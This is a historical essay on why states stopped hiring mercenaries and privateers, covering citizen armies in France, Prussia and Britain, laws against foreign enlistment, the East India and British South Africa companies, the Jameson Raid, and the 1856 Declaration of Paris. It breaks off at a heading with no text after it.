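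The political scientist Deborah Avant, in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000), doubts that French success came from the spirit of free citizens fighting for their own country, as people at the time believed. She draws on the historian T. C. W. Blanning, who thought poverty helped the French more than zeal did. The government could not afford a proper supply train, so its armies lived off the land and moved faster than their opponents. Revolutionary leaders and then Napoleon had obvious reasons to credit citizen soldiers, though Napoleon's own forces included contingents from the Netherlands, Westphalia and Naples.

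Prussia had been moving in the opposite direction. A 1792 law exempted more Prussian subjects from service, which made foreign recruits more important. Officers often preferred foreigners anyway. Captains were supposed to keep a fixed proportion of natives and foreigners, but many sent the natives home on leave and kept the foreigners under arms.

Then in October 1806 Napoleon's armies destroyed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. A lack of citizen soldiers was not clearly to blame. At Auerstedt the Prussians outnumbered the French by about 48,000 to 26,000. Their commander, the duke of Brunswick, wasted time arguing for a cautious defence, princes insisted on their own commands, and the king thought spies beneath him, so he knew little about where the French were. Conservative officers reasonably concluded that Prussia needed better generals and more training.

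They lost the argument because the king no longer trusted his conservative advisers and appointed reformers to the commission that investigated the defeat. The reformers, among them Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, already had plans to bind the army to the nation, open the officer corps to commoners by examination and abolish the harshest corporal punishments. Their civilian allies wanted to end serfdom and eventually create some form of national representation. In 1813, when Prussia rose against Napoleon, it stopped recruiting foreigners and made all men liable to serve.

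Prussia was on the winning side this time, and people again credited the citizen army, though the evidence was thin. The new militia had only about 20,000 poorly trained men, while the regular army had 65,000 and was not much larger than in 1806. But Prussia's much more spectacular victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 made its army the model for other states.

### Britain's foreign legions

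Britain resisted adopting a citizen army longer than any other major power. Wellington had beaten the French in Spain with an army that included many Germans, and neither Parliament nor the officers wanted a change. Officers bought their commissions, which members of Parliament liked because it put the army in the hands of gentlemen with property to lose. They remembered that Oliver Cromwell had used an army against Parliament in the 1650s.

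When Britain ran short of men for the Crimean War against Russia in 1854, the government proposed to hire foreigners, as its predecessors had always done. The plan met a hostility that earlier governments had seldom faced. Lord Derby, who led the opposition, told the House of Lords that hiring mercenaries had always been "the surest mark of the weakness of a nation". In the Commons, Thomas Duncombe associated them with corrupt governments and the crushing of liberty. Others argued on practical grounds, in Avant's summary, that recruiting on the Continent would annoy possible allies and look desperate, and that foreign governments would let only the dregs of their populations go. Supporters replied that Britain had always used foreign soldiers and that raising so many men at home would upset the labour market.

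Parliament passed the bill, and Britain recruited 16,500 Germans, Italians and Swiss. The war ended before any of them reached the fighting. Thomson calls this the last time a state raised an army of foreigners, but in the 1860s the pope was still defending Rome with French, Belgian, Swiss and Irish recruits.

The British army performed poorly in the Crimea and, soon afterward, in the Indian rebellion of 1857, which gave reformers a chance to change it. From 1870 Edward Cardwell, the secretary of state for war, removed the remaining royal control over the army, which eased Parliament's old fear of it. He also abolished the sale of commissions and introduced shorter terms of service, so that Britain would have a reserve of trained men and would no longer need to hire foreigners. The reforms were intended in large part to save money, and they kept the army a volunteer force.

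Avant explains the whole sequence by arguing that governments reformed their armies when a military failure had discredited the old methods and the ruling group was divided, or at least not united against change. She applies this explanation to six cases.

| Case | Military failure? | Ruling group divided? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France after the Seven Years' War | Yes | Yes | Reform |
| Prussia before 1806 | No | Yes | Plans only |
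| Prussia after 1806 | Yes | Yes | Reform |
| Britain after the American Revolution | Yes | No | Little reform |
| Britain after 1815 | No | No | No reform |
| Britain in the 1870s | Yes | Yes | Reform |

The pattern is neat, and Britain after the American Revolution usefully shows that defeat alone did not bring much reform. But the last row fits less well. Britain won the Crimean War, so Avant has to count "embarrassment" as the shock, and the main reforms came fourteen years after the peace. She does acknowledge that by then British reformers could also point to Prussia. Knowing that reform succeeded also makes it easier to see a ruling group as divided.

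Her more important claim is that states had workable alternatives to citizen armies. A small professional army, open to foreigners, suited the technology of 1800 and had defenders in Prussia. She suggests that if the conservatives had controlled the inquiry into the defeats at Jena and Auerstedt, Europe might have remembered the citizen army as a failed French experiment. Nobody can test that directly, but it is plausible. The military evidence from 1806 and 1813 was weak, which left a lot of room for politics to determine what people learned from those battles.

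### Forty-nine laws against foreign service

A state that fills its own army with citizens may still let them fight for someone else. During the nineteenth century, states began to restrict such service, following the model of the United States' Neutrality Act of 1794. Thomson lists the laws of 49 states up to 1938, sorted here by the earliest date she gives for each state.

| Period | States with a first listed law | Examples |
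|---|---|---|
| 1794–1800 | 1 | United States |
| 1801–50 | 12 | Denmark, France, Britain, Russia |
| 1851–70 | 5 | Portugal, Switzerland |
| 1871–1900 | 13 | Germany, Spain, Mexico, Brazil |
| 1901–38 | 18 | Norway, Argentina, Turkey |

The total is slightly inflated because Thomson counts Hanover as well as the German Reich, and three Italian states as well as united Italy. Some dates are also doubtful. Her list gives 1804 for Sweden and 1852 for Portugal, but another of her tables gives 1904 and 1886. She also mentions that Britain and the Netherlands had permanent laws before 1800, earlier than the ones listed. Even so, the laws clearly spread slowly, and 31 of the 49 date from after 1870.

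Many of these laws also fell short of a full ban. Sixteen states prohibited only recruiting on their territory, so a citizen could still go abroad and join a foreign army. Eight prohibited only enlisting, thirteen prohibited both, and the other twelve had vaguer laws against acts that might provoke another state. In many cases the government could give permission. Penalties ranged from fines to exile, and under its Civil Code of 1804 France could strip a man of his status as a Frenchman for joining a foreign army.

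Neutrality is the obvious explanation for these laws. A state's neutrality depends on the belligerents believing in it, and if its citizens enlist on one side, the other side may treat the state as an enemy. Thomson argues that once the United States had shown that a neutral could control its citizens by law, belligerents could expect other neutrals to do the same.

She then tests this explanation and finds it insufficient. If states passed the laws to stay out of particular wars, temporary measures would have been enough, yet these laws were permanent. She finds a stronger test in Latin America, where only two of twenty states, Ecuador and Honduras, passed their laws during a war in the region, and three more did so within a year or two of such a war. None of the Latin American states that lacked a law in 1914 adopted one during the First World War.

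Thomson therefore treats neutrality as secondary. States wanted a monopoly on their people's military service, and their duties as neutrals gave them a respectable reason to claim it. Weak governments in Latin America, for example, wanted to stop citizens from plotting with foreign states or raising their own armies.

The test is a little hard on neutrality, since a sensible legislature might prepare in peacetime for the next war. The British laws also fit it better than she allows. She notes that the act of 1819 barred natural-born subjects from any foreign army, whether or not it was at war, and takes this as a sign that more than neutrality was involved. But Parliament passed it while Simón Bolívar was recruiting between 5,000 and 6,000 Britons to fight Spain, with which Britain was at peace. The act of 1870, which followed the outbreak of the Franco-Prussian War, covered all British subjects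 but only barred them from serving a state at war with a friend of Britain. (Avant attributes this ban to the Army Enlistment Act of the same year, but it was the Foreign Enlistment Act.)

Avant's stronger objection is that if such laws had ended mercenary armies by cutting off the supply, some states would have tried to buy soldiers and failed, and she finds little evidence of this. At least one such attempt did fail. During the Crimean War, British agents tried to recruit in the United States, and in 1856 Washington expelled the British minister over it. Still, the Prussian case supports Avant. Prussia stopped hiring foreigners in 1813 because its reformers believed citizens fought better, and Thomson records no Prussian law against foreign service. Thomson explains why states restricted what their citizens could do abroad, while Avant mainly explains whom states chose to employ, so their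 accounts compete less than either suggests.

### Was it wrong to fight for money?

The international relations scholar Sarah Percy argues in *Mercenaries* (2007) that both accounts leave out morality. In her view, Europeans have long held a norm against mercenaries because they use force outside legitimate control and fight for personal gain instead of a common cause. She argues that the move to citizen armies cannot be explained without this norm.

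Derby's speech is the kind of evidence she needs. British politicians in 1854 plainly thought that hiring foreigners was shameful, or at least that calling it shameful would hurt the government, but the government hired them anyway. In *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm*, Liu and Kinsey find that policymakers were broadly indifferent to mercenaries, in the Crimean War among other cases. They trace the legal restrictions to other principles, including neutrality and freedom of movement. "Indifferent" is too strong for the debates of 1854, though it describes the outcome well enough.

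Timing is a bigger problem for Percy's argument. She holds that the moral objection to mercenaries has existed in essentially the same form since the Middle Ages, as Richard Bradshaw points out in *A Review of Mercenaries* (2009). Rulers hired mercenaries throughout those centuries, so the objection cannot by itself explain why they stopped in the nineteenth. It could have mattered once something else had changed. For instance, Prussian reformers who wanted to replace foreigners with citizens did not have to persuade anyone that fighting for one's country was nobler than fighting for pay.

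Bradshaw also objects that Percy looks only at Europe. He says the use of mercenaries declined in western Europe and India during the nineteenth century but continued, and often grew, in the Ottoman Empire, Africa, Latin America and China. European states that filled their home armies with citizens used other people to conquer and garrison their colonies. Chinese officials had preferred farmer-soldiers to hired foreigners for about two thousand years, but still hired nomadic warriors whenever a crisis seemed to require it.

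They did so again in the 1860s, during the Taiping rebellion. Merchants and other wealthy residents of Shanghai paid for a force under an American adventurer, Frederick Townsend Ward. It began with Filipino and Western mercenaries and later became a Chinese army under foreign command. Ward died in 1862, and a British officer, Charles Gordon, took command the next year, less than a decade after Derby had called hired soldiers a mark of national weakness.

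## Trading companies that waged war, 1600 to 1923

The merchants of Shanghai paid for an army during a single emergency, but by then European trading companies had been keeping armies for more than two centuries. Some of these companies could decide whom to fight, whereas a privateer could only join a war that his king had already begun. In 1661 the English East India Company gained the right to start wars against non-Christians.

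### What a charter granted

In the 1590s, merchants in several Dutch towns formed companies to trade with Asia. In March 1602 the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, merged them into the Dutch East India Company. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2021), in *An Admiralty for Asia*, call the company a hybrid, with elements of a traditional partnership and a governing structure copied from existing public-private ventures. Any resident could buy shares, and a board of seventeen decided how many ships to send and where.

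Elizabeth I had chartered the English company on 31 December 1600, but with far fewer powers than the Dutch one. *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen 2009) gives the Dutch charter in English. *The Government of India* (Ilbert 1922) covers the English charters one by one.

| Power | Dutch company | English company |
|---|---|---|
| Trade monopoly from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan | 21 years from 1602 | 15 years from 1600, no fixed term from 1609 |
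| Forts | 1602 | 1661 |
| Treaties | 1602, in the name of the States General | 1661, peace with non-Christian peoples |
| War | No clause | 1661, against non-Christian peoples |
| Troops | 1602 | 1661 for defending its posts, 1683 for raising armies |
| Courts | 1602 | 1661, after narrower powers to punish its own men |
| Coinage | No clause | 1677, at Bombay |

*The Rise of the Company-State* traces the Dutch company's sovereign powers to a single clause of its charter, article 35, which let it make agreements with Asian rulers, build strongholds, appoint governors and judges, and keep armed forces. Most of the charter concerned audits, expenses and the weighing of spices.

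Thomson reads the charter as also granting a right to wage defensive war, but no clause in the translation mentions making war. The States General clearly expected some fighting, since they set out how to divide ships captured from Spanish or Portuguese attackers. The company would recover its losses before the state and the admiral took their shares. Another clause covered cases where anyone cheated or mistreated the company's people. It allowed the company to make good the loss by whatever means were most appropriate and report to the admiralty when the ships came home. This was close to a standing letter of reprisal, except that the merchant no longer had to seek justice first.

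The States General kept some control over the company. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to both, and the States General had to approve the company's senior appointments. But the state could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent.

According to Thomson, several leading investors in the earlier companies objected to the arrangement from the start and sold their shares, because they had joined to trade peacefully. Military items had already made up 30 per cent of the cost of those companies' voyages, and the share rose to between 50 and 70 per cent after 1602. Forts in the clove-growing Moluccas had cost 1.72 million florins by 1612, almost a third of the company's initial capital. The company used its treaties to recover such costs. According to World History Commons, it offered local rulers protection in return for their spice harvests at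 a fixed price, then enforced the bargain with its own troops.

The English company acquired its powers more slowly. Elizabeth delayed its first charter for fifteen months because she was negotiating peace with Spain, and she barred the company from trading in places held by friendly Christian rulers who objected. The company could make rules for its employees and fine or imprison them, but these powers were too weak to deal with murder or mutiny on a long voyage, so in 1615 the king let it authorize its commanders to use martial law, with a jury in capital cases.

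Later kings gave the company broader powers. Charles II received Bombay as part of his Portuguese wife's dowry and in 1669 granted it to the company for £10 a year, allowing the king's soldiers there to join the company's service if they wished. In 1683 he gave the company full power to raise armies and make war on "heathen nations" in its area, but kept the right to intervene. In 1686 James II let it appoint admirals. The next year he allowed it to found a municipality at Madras under its own seal, with a mayor, aldermen and local taxes. The company's governor had asked to use the company's seal because he thought men with royal commissions would become too haughty to manage.

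Ilbert, a former law member of the government of India, thought the circumstances of the seventeenth century justified such a monopoly. European states had no diplomatic relations with most of Asia, rival traders fought one another, and no state could support more than one company strong enough to survive. Thomson is more persuaded by the economists Anderson and Tollison, who argue that the forts mainly kept competitors out. Companies said they needed forts for protection against hostile natives, yet they sold cannon to those same natives. Both accounts can be true of the same fort, because a company that needed protection from the Portuguese could also use its guns against an unlicensed English merchant.

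### A government before it had an empire

Ilbert treats the English company as a trader before 1765 and a ruler afterward. The historian Philip Stern, who coined the term "company-state", rejects this division. He sees the company as a government in its own right from the seventeenth century, with its own subjects, courts and political aims. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, adopt his view and quote his complaint that scholars had neglected such bodies because they assumed that "states are for politics, companies are for profits".

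The charters support Stern's view. A body that taxes a town, tries its criminals and mints its coins is governing it, however few people live there. The company also went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, more than seventy years before it conquered Bengal. It lost and had to ask the emperor's pardon. Even Ilbert says that the Bombay charter of 1669 shows a trading association turning into a territorial sovereign.

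Thomas Hobbes, a contemporary of the early trading companies, compared corporations to worms in the entrails of a natural man. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) revives the comparison in a discussion of technology billionaires.

Stern's argument also helps explain why the company was hard to control. It held some powers from the English Crown and others from Asian rulers, and could appeal to whichever suited it. But "in its own right" slightly overstates the company's independence, since the king could end its charter on three years' notice. Ilbert's dividing line also still marks a real change. Before the 1760s the company governed scattered ports and lived mainly by trade, but afterward it governed millions of people and relied increasingly on their taxes.

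### Plassey, Bengal and the crash of 1772

The English and French companies fought each other in southern India between 1745 and 1761, and both learned to drill large numbers of Indian soldiers, called sepoys, in the European manner. The nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, the richest province of the fading Mughal Empire, seized the English company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, a company officer, recaptured it and then conspired with the nawab's commander, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in June 1757 Clive defeated the nawab's far larger army, much of which stood aside, and the company made Mir Jafar nawab.

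A royal charter of 1758 let the company keep the plunder from wars it fought entirely with its own forces. It could also hand back conquered territory by treaty, but it needed the Crown's permission if it had taken the land from a European power. A second victory, at Buxar in 1764, left it the strongest power in north-eastern India. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company took the money and maintained the army, while a powerless nawab remained responsible for criminal justice. Ilbert writes that Clive wanted real territorial power without claiming it in name.

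Clive told the directors that Bengal would bring them about £1.65 million a year after expenses. The shareholders promptly voted to raise their dividend from 6 per cent to 10 and then to 12½. From 1767, Parliament made the company pay £400,000 a year to keep its new territory.

These sums depended on profits that did not exist. Ilbert, quoting the historian W. E. H. Lecky, puts the company's debts at more than £6 million. It was supporting an army of about 30,000 and paying about £1 million a year to the emperor, the nawab and other Indian notables. Its employees were doing much better. Their salaries were still tiny (earlier in the century a writer, the lowest grade, had earned £10 a year after five years in India), but most of their income came from private trade, bribes and extortion. A parliamentary committee found that Bengal's princes and other inhabitants had given £5.9 million in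 such payments between 1757 and 1766, not counting Clive's reward after Plassey.

In 1769 Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated the company's forces in the south and dictated the peace terms. The next year, by Ilbert's figure, a famine killed more than a third of Bengal's people. The directors kept declaring dividends of 12 per cent or more. In July 1772 they admitted that they were nearly £1.3 million short of what they had to pay in the next three months, and in August they asked the prime minister, Lord North, for a loan.

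The army kept growing, from 9,000 sepoys in 1765 to 100,000 by 1782, according to Thomson. Her first figure is hard to reconcile with Lecky's 30,000 for a few years later, though his total includes Europeans and she may have counted only part of the force. Either figure implies a very large increase by 1782.

### How Parliament took control

Lord North's government used the East India Company's need for money to take some control over it. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million, restricted its dividends and passed the Regulating Act. The act named a governor-general and four councillors for Bengal and banned them from taking presents. During their first five years, only the king could remove them, and only at the directors' request. The company's governments at Madras and Bombay could no longer begin a war or make a treaty with an Indian ruler without the governor-general's consent,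 except in an emergency or on direct orders from the company. The directors had to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and civil and military affairs. That May the House of Commons had also resolved that everything won by military force or treaty belonged to the state.

The new system worked badly. Three of the councillors opposed the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and for a time outvoted him. The new supreme court in Calcutta also quarrelled with the council over whom the court could try. After another war in the south, the Commons resolved in 1782 that Hastings should be recalled, but the company's shareholders overruled both the Commons and their own directors and kept him in office.

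William Pitt's act of 1784 gave a government minister the final say over the East India Company's wars. It created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, which could read all the company's papers and rewrite its dispatches on government, war and revenue. The act also let the Crown recall any of the company's officials. It declared that conquest in India was "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", and it barred the governor-general from starting a war without orders from London unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to attack the British or their allies. The board could give those orders through a secret committee of the company's directors.

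The state had therefore taken over the decision to fight long before it owned the company's army. In 1788, when the board sent four royal regiments to India and charged the company for them, Pitt told the Commons that the whole army there ought to belong to the king. Parliament instead limited how many royal troops the company had to pay for.

Wars continued under state control. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, annexed so much territory that the company was soon in financial trouble again. Napoleon had closed European ports to British merchants, who demanded access to Asian ports instead. The company replied that it could not afford to govern without its monopoly, but it had kept its accounts so badly that nobody could tell whether most of its trade was profitable. In 1813 an act of Parliament opened the India trade to all British subjects but let the company keep its monopoly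 of tea and of trade with China. The act also referred to the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the company's territories, whereas earlier acts had avoided the question of sovereignty.

No comparable crisis preceded the act of 1833. Ilbert connected the act with the Whig reformers who had just come to power, and he thought the monopoly had outlived the conditions that once justified it. Parliament ended the China monopoly and ordered the company to close its commercial business. The company still had one of the largest armies in the world. It was to govern India in trust for the king, and its shareholders would receive £630,000 a year from Indian revenues.

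A mutiny in its own army ended the East India Company's rule in India. In May 1857 sepoys at Meerut mutinied after a rumour that their new cartridges were greased with beef and pork fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. They also had older grievances over pay, conditions of service and the annexation of Indian states. Most of the Bengal army joined the mutiny or broke up, and the revolt spread to civilians across northern India. British forces needed more than a year to crush it. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's remaining powers, including its armies, to the Crown. The company remained a legal entity until the government dissolved it in 1874.

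### Why the companies rose and fell

Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states succeeded because seventeenth-century states were weak. A king who could barely tax his own country could not pay for a distant empire, but he could grant merchants a monopoly and have them pay for it. The companies also kept their investors' capital from one voyage to the next, so they could survive a lost fleet or a fall in the price of pepper. Because they owned warships and forts, they did not have to buy protection. They could also flatter or submit to an Asian ruler without humiliating their king.

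Directors in London and Amsterdam could not supervise employees whose letters took months to arrive. The Hudson's Bay Company, which ruled a vast fur-trading territory in North America, tried to control its employees by paying bonuses, searching its supply ships and intercepting private letters. The English East India Company let its employees trade on their own account to give them a stake in its success. The Portuguese crown sent officials to Asia for three-year terms, and many embezzled its revenue. French kings also founded companies, but they broke their promises to investors, who then had to be pushed into buying shares.

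The argument works well for the seventeenth century, when the Dutch company captured one Portuguese stronghold after another, but less well for the English company in Bengal. Private trade, which Phillips and Sharman credit with aligning the interests of the company and its employees, had been a cheap way to motivate a clerk in a coastal warehouse. Once the company controlled the government, the same clerk could extort money from a whole district. The company's accounts show that its employees gained, and the practice helped to bankrupt the company.

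They give two reasons for the decline. From the middle of the eighteenth century, companies conquered large territories that cost more to defend and govern than they earned. The Dutch company's administrative costs exceeded its trading revenue for most of that century, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Over the nineteenth century, European states also learned to defend and govern distant territories themselves, with professional officials and forces that they could send anywhere. In 1870 the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its powers of government to Canada, after officials in London and the Canadian colonies concluded that the company could not keep the United States out.

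The first reason explains the crisis of 1772 almost exactly. The second fits Britain's takeover in India less well, because in 1773 and 1784 Parliament had no colonial service ready to replace the company's and did not try to build one. It took over the company's most important decisions and left the company's employees to carry them out for another seventy years. A state could evidently control a company's wars before it could rule the company's territory.

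### The companies that came back

Even if company rule had ended by 1870, it soon revived. In the 1880s Britain chartered new companies for North Borneo, the Niger, East Africa and southern Africa, and Germany and Portugal set up others. Phillips and Sharman consider the results disappointing or farcical. Governments soon had to take over the German companies and the British East Africa Company, while others kept operating at a loss. In their view, company rule had stopped working, but nobody had come to think it unacceptable in principle.

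The new charters were also weaker than the old ones. Ilbert notes that the Crown had spent decades recovering its supremacy from the East India Company, and now drafted charters to preserve that supremacy from the outset.

The British South Africa Company is the strongest counterexample to the view that these companies did not matter. The diamond magnate Cecil Rhodes obtained its charter in 1889. In 1890 it occupied Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe, and in 1893 its volunteers and police used machine guns to destroy the neighbouring Ndebele kingdom. It later administered about 440,000 square miles. Its shareholders received no dividends from this, so Phillips and Sharman are right to call it a commercial failure. But a private company was still conquering African kingdoms a generation after Parliament had ended company rule in India.

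### The Jameson Raid

The company's next target was the Transvaal, a white-ruled republic of Dutch-speaking Boers under President Paul Kruger, which had the richest goldfields in the world. Foreigners, many of them British, did much of the mining and paid most of the taxes but were rarely allowed to vote. By 1895 Rhodes was the company's managing director and prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony. He and his business partner Alfred Beit paid for a plan to overthrow Kruger. Mine owners and other leading foreigners would start an uprising in Johannesburg, and company police would ride in from the border to support them. Most of the company's directors in London did not know about the plan.

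Leander Starr Jameson, who administered the company's territory and was a close friend of Rhodes, gathered the force at Pitsani, on the Transvaal's western border. He had an undated letter from the Johannesburg leaders begging him to come and protect women and children. They had written it weeks earlier so that he could date it and use it when he needed an excuse.

At the end of December the conspirators in Johannesburg lost their nerve, partly because they could not agree on whether to fight under the British flag. Messages from Johannesburg and Cape Town told Jameson to wait. He crossed the border anyway on 29 December 1895 with about 500 men, perhaps hoping to force the rising to begin. His troopers failed to cut the telegraph line to Pretoria, the Transvaal's capital, so Kruger's government knew almost at once. Jameson ignored an order to turn back from Sir Hercules Robinson, the British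 high commissioner in Cape Town. Boer forces surrounded him at Doornkop, a short ride from Johannesburg, and he surrendered on 2 January 1896, after fewer than twenty of his men had been killed.

Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary in London, expected a rising. In the autumn he had given the company the strip of borderland from which Jameson set out, officially so that it could protect a railway. On 18 December he wrote to a senior official that the rising should come at once or wait a year or two. On 29 December, before he knew that Jameson had moved, he cabled Robinson that he would act against the company under its charter if its police invaded. He repudiated the raid as soon as the news arrived.

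A House of Commons committee cleared Chamberlain in 1897 without seeing all the evidence. Rhodes's solicitor refused to hand over a set of telegrams between the company's agents in London and Cape Town, and the committee did not force him to. Chamberlain probably knew that the company's police were on the border to help a rising if one broke out. The evidence that he approved an invasion without a rising is much weaker. He could disown the venture if it failed, as James I could with the Virginia Company.

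Disowning a company's attack was harder than it had been in James's day. The German emperor publicly congratulated Kruger on defending his country without help from friendly powers, which infuriated the British public and turned the raid into a quarrel between two great powers. Kruger handed Jameson and his officers over to Britain. Britain had to show that it punished such attacks, so it tried the men under the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, which banned private expeditions against friendly states.

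| Who | What happened |
|---|---|
| Jameson | Fifteen months in prison; released after about four because of illness; prime minister of the Cape from 1904 |
| Five of his officers | Five to ten months in prison |
| Four leaders in Johannesburg | A Transvaal court sentenced them to death, then Kruger's government accepted £25,000 from each |
| Sir Graham Bower, Robinson's secretary | Admitted that he had known of the plan; demoted to a post in Mauritius |
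| Rhodes | Resigned as prime minister and company director; censured by the Commons committee but never tried; back on the board in 1898 |
| Chamberlain | Remained colonial secretary |

The Transvaal also claimed almost £1.7 million from Britain, including £1 million for "moral and intellectual damage". Britain had still not paid when the two countries went to war in 1899.

The raid had taken most of the police out of the company's territory. In March 1896 the Ndebele rose against company rule, and many of the Shona, the people of Mashonaland, followed in June. The company needed imperial troops to defeat them. The British government put a Crown officer in command of the company's armed forces and in 1898 installed a resident commissioner to monitor the company's administration. The state took control of the use of force and left the company to run the country, much as it had in India in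 1784.

The company kept its charter, its administration, and its mines and railways. It also believed it owned all the land it had not yet given to settlers, until the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the empire's highest court, ruled in 1918 that the land belonged to the Crown. The Commons had laid down the same principle for Bengal in 1773. After the ruling, the company had little reason to keep paying for a government. In 1923 Britain annexed Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, granted its white settlers self-government and agreed to pay the company £3.75 million. The Colonial Office took over Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, the following year. The company kept its mineral rights and, free of the cost of governing, paid its first dividend.

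## The 1856 Declaration of Paris

Seven powers met in Paris in 1856 to end the Crimean War, in which Britain and France had fought Russia on the side of the Ottoman Empire. On 16 April they signed a declaration of four short rules for war at sea. The first abolished privateering permanently. Britain agreed to this even though it still ruled India through a chartered company and had just recruited a foreign legion for the war. The other three rules settled an old quarrel over neutral trade, and many states accepted the ban on privateers in order to get them.

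### The quarrel over neutral trade

British and French captors had opposite rules for neutral trade (Yeneroğlu and Budak, 2024, *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*). The British went by who owned the goods, so they seized enemy goods on neutral ships but spared neutral goods on enemy ships. The French went by the ship's flag, so they spared enemy goods on neutral ships but seized neutral goods on enemy ships. Neutral shipowners preferred the French rule, known as "free ships, free goods", because it let them carry a belligerent's trade throughout a war. Both countries also seized contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy fight, but states had never agreed on which goods counted.

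France could not fight Britain without neutral ships. In *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, the British jurist Francis Piggott (1919) quotes a French naval minister who learned in 1778 that Britain was taking ship timber and naval stores from Dutch vessels, and warned that France would lose its supplies for the following year. Neutrals had their own reasons to object. A British diplomat in Copenhagen reported that the Danes would never give up selling salted provisions to belligerents, and that some of the royal family were in the business. Piggott chose his evidence to suit his view that Britain should never have given way, but it does show how much money was at stake.

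Privateers made the quarrel worse. Before Britain announced the Rule of 1756, its privateers had brought 153 French and 35 neutral vessels before the prize courts. In 1758, the year of the announcement, they brought in 128 French and 130 neutral vessels, raising the neutral share from less than a fifth to half. The elder William Pitt, who was directing the war, feared that a joint fleet of the northern neutrals, sent down the Channel to protect their merchants, would slip into Brest and join the French. He pressed the prize courts to release neutral ships and tried to restrain the privateers.

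The neutrals did combine in 1780, during the American war. Russia declared that neutral ships could sail freely between the ports of countries at war and that enemy goods aboard them were safe from seizure. It also excluded shipbuilding materials from contraband and rejected "paper" blockades, those announced without enough ships to enforce them. Denmark, Sweden and then other neutrals joined this Armed Neutrality, and Britain relaxed its practice. Russia revived the league in 1800, but it collapsed the next year after the British destroyed the Danish fleet and assassins killed the tsar.

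Governments had tried much less hard to limit privateering itself. In 1675 Sweden and the Dutch Republic agreed not to use privateers against each other, but ignored the agreement as soon as they were at war. Benjamin Franklin, who thought the practice an "enormity", negotiated a similar clause in the 1785 treaty between the United States and Prussia. The two countries were unlikely to fight at sea, so the promise barely restricted them, yet they dropped it when they renewed the treaty in 1799. Franklin proposed the same thing to Britain without success.

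The United States was the most persistent advocate of neutral trade after 1776, but it was not consistent. In the Jay Treaty of 1794, it accepted Britain's right to take enemy goods from American ships. It also relied on privateers more than other states did, because farmers in the interior did not want to pay for a large navy. In any war with Britain, the government expected to arm merchant ships instead.

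### A war without privateers

In January 1854, before Britain and France entered the war, Sweden and Denmark told the likely belligerents how they would behave as neutrals. They would keep privateers out of their ports and admit prizes only in distress. In return they expected security for their ships and cargoes. Britain needed their goodwill, since its fleet would have to operate in the Baltic.

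The two allies also needed a common rule. If they kept their old ones, a French captain would release a Danish ship carrying Russian goods and a British captain would stop it the next day. The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, proposed that each country suspend its harsher practice without admitting it had been wrong. Britain would stop seizing enemy goods on neutral ships, and France would stop seizing neutral goods on enemy ships.

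The agreement nearly failed because the British draft also kept the Rule of 1756. Drouyn answered that France had opposed the rule for a century and could not now proclaim it. The British cabinet dropped the clause at the last moment, and on 28 March 1854 Britain issued its declaration to neutrals. France adopted the same terms. Both governments described the concessions as temporary and said they did not intend to issue letters of marque.

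The allies' stated reason for not commissioning privateers was humanitarian: they wanted to restrict the war "to the regularly organised forces of the country". But privateers would have had little to do. One member of Parliament pointed out that most Russian produce at sea no longer belonged to Russians, and the allied navies could blockade the Baltic and the Black Sea by themselves. Privateers would mainly have stopped neutrals, whom the allies were trying to please. Commissioning none of their own also let the allies ask neutral governments to shut out Russian privateers.

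American ships were the main worry. In February 1854 the French government learned that the tsar was seeking Washington's consent to issue Russian letters of marque to American citizens. Russia had few merchant ships to lose, while Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet. American captains with Russian commissions could have attacked British trade in every ocean, and Britain could not have retaliated against American shipping without risking war with the United States as well.

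The British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, praised American treaties that required a neutral to punish its citizens as pirates if they took privateering commissions. He then proposed a treaty among Britain, France and the United States under which all privateers would be "considered and punished as pirates". James Buchanan, the American minister in London, replied that it would be better to stop all attacks on private property at sea, which would leave privateers with nothing to take. Britain withdrew its proposal before Washington formally answered.

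John Mason, Buchanan's counterpart in Paris, saw an easier way to keep Americans out of Russian service. He argued that the American coast was too long for the government to stop every ship fitting out as a privateer unless the public wanted the law enforced. If the allies let neutrals trade in peace, American merchants could profit safely and would help enforce the law. Captains would also struggle to find a court that could condemn their prizes. Piggott found no record of any American accepting a Russian commission, but that does not prove Mason right, since Russian privateering might have failed for other reasons.

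Historians disagree about why Britain gave way, and Yeneroğlu and Budak collect their explanations. Piggott blamed liberal ideas and Clarendon, who he thought had always meant to give up the British rule permanently. H. W. Malkin stressed the fear of American privateers, and Olive Anderson stressed the benefits to British trade. Jan Martin Lemnitzer, who used a wider range of archives, adds the danger of a third Armed Neutrality led by Sweden. Lord Palmerston, who was in the cabinet in 1854, told Parliament in 1862 that harsher treatment of neutrals might have driven the United States into an alliance with Russia, according to *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, a history of the diplomacy of 1861.

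These motives are compatible, and there is good contemporary evidence for the American one. In March 1854 Clarendon read Buchanan the draft declaration and told him that their earlier conversation had helped persuade the cabinet. Clarendon may have been flattering an ambassador, but he would hardly have read him an unfinished draft if American opinion had not mattered.

### The bargain

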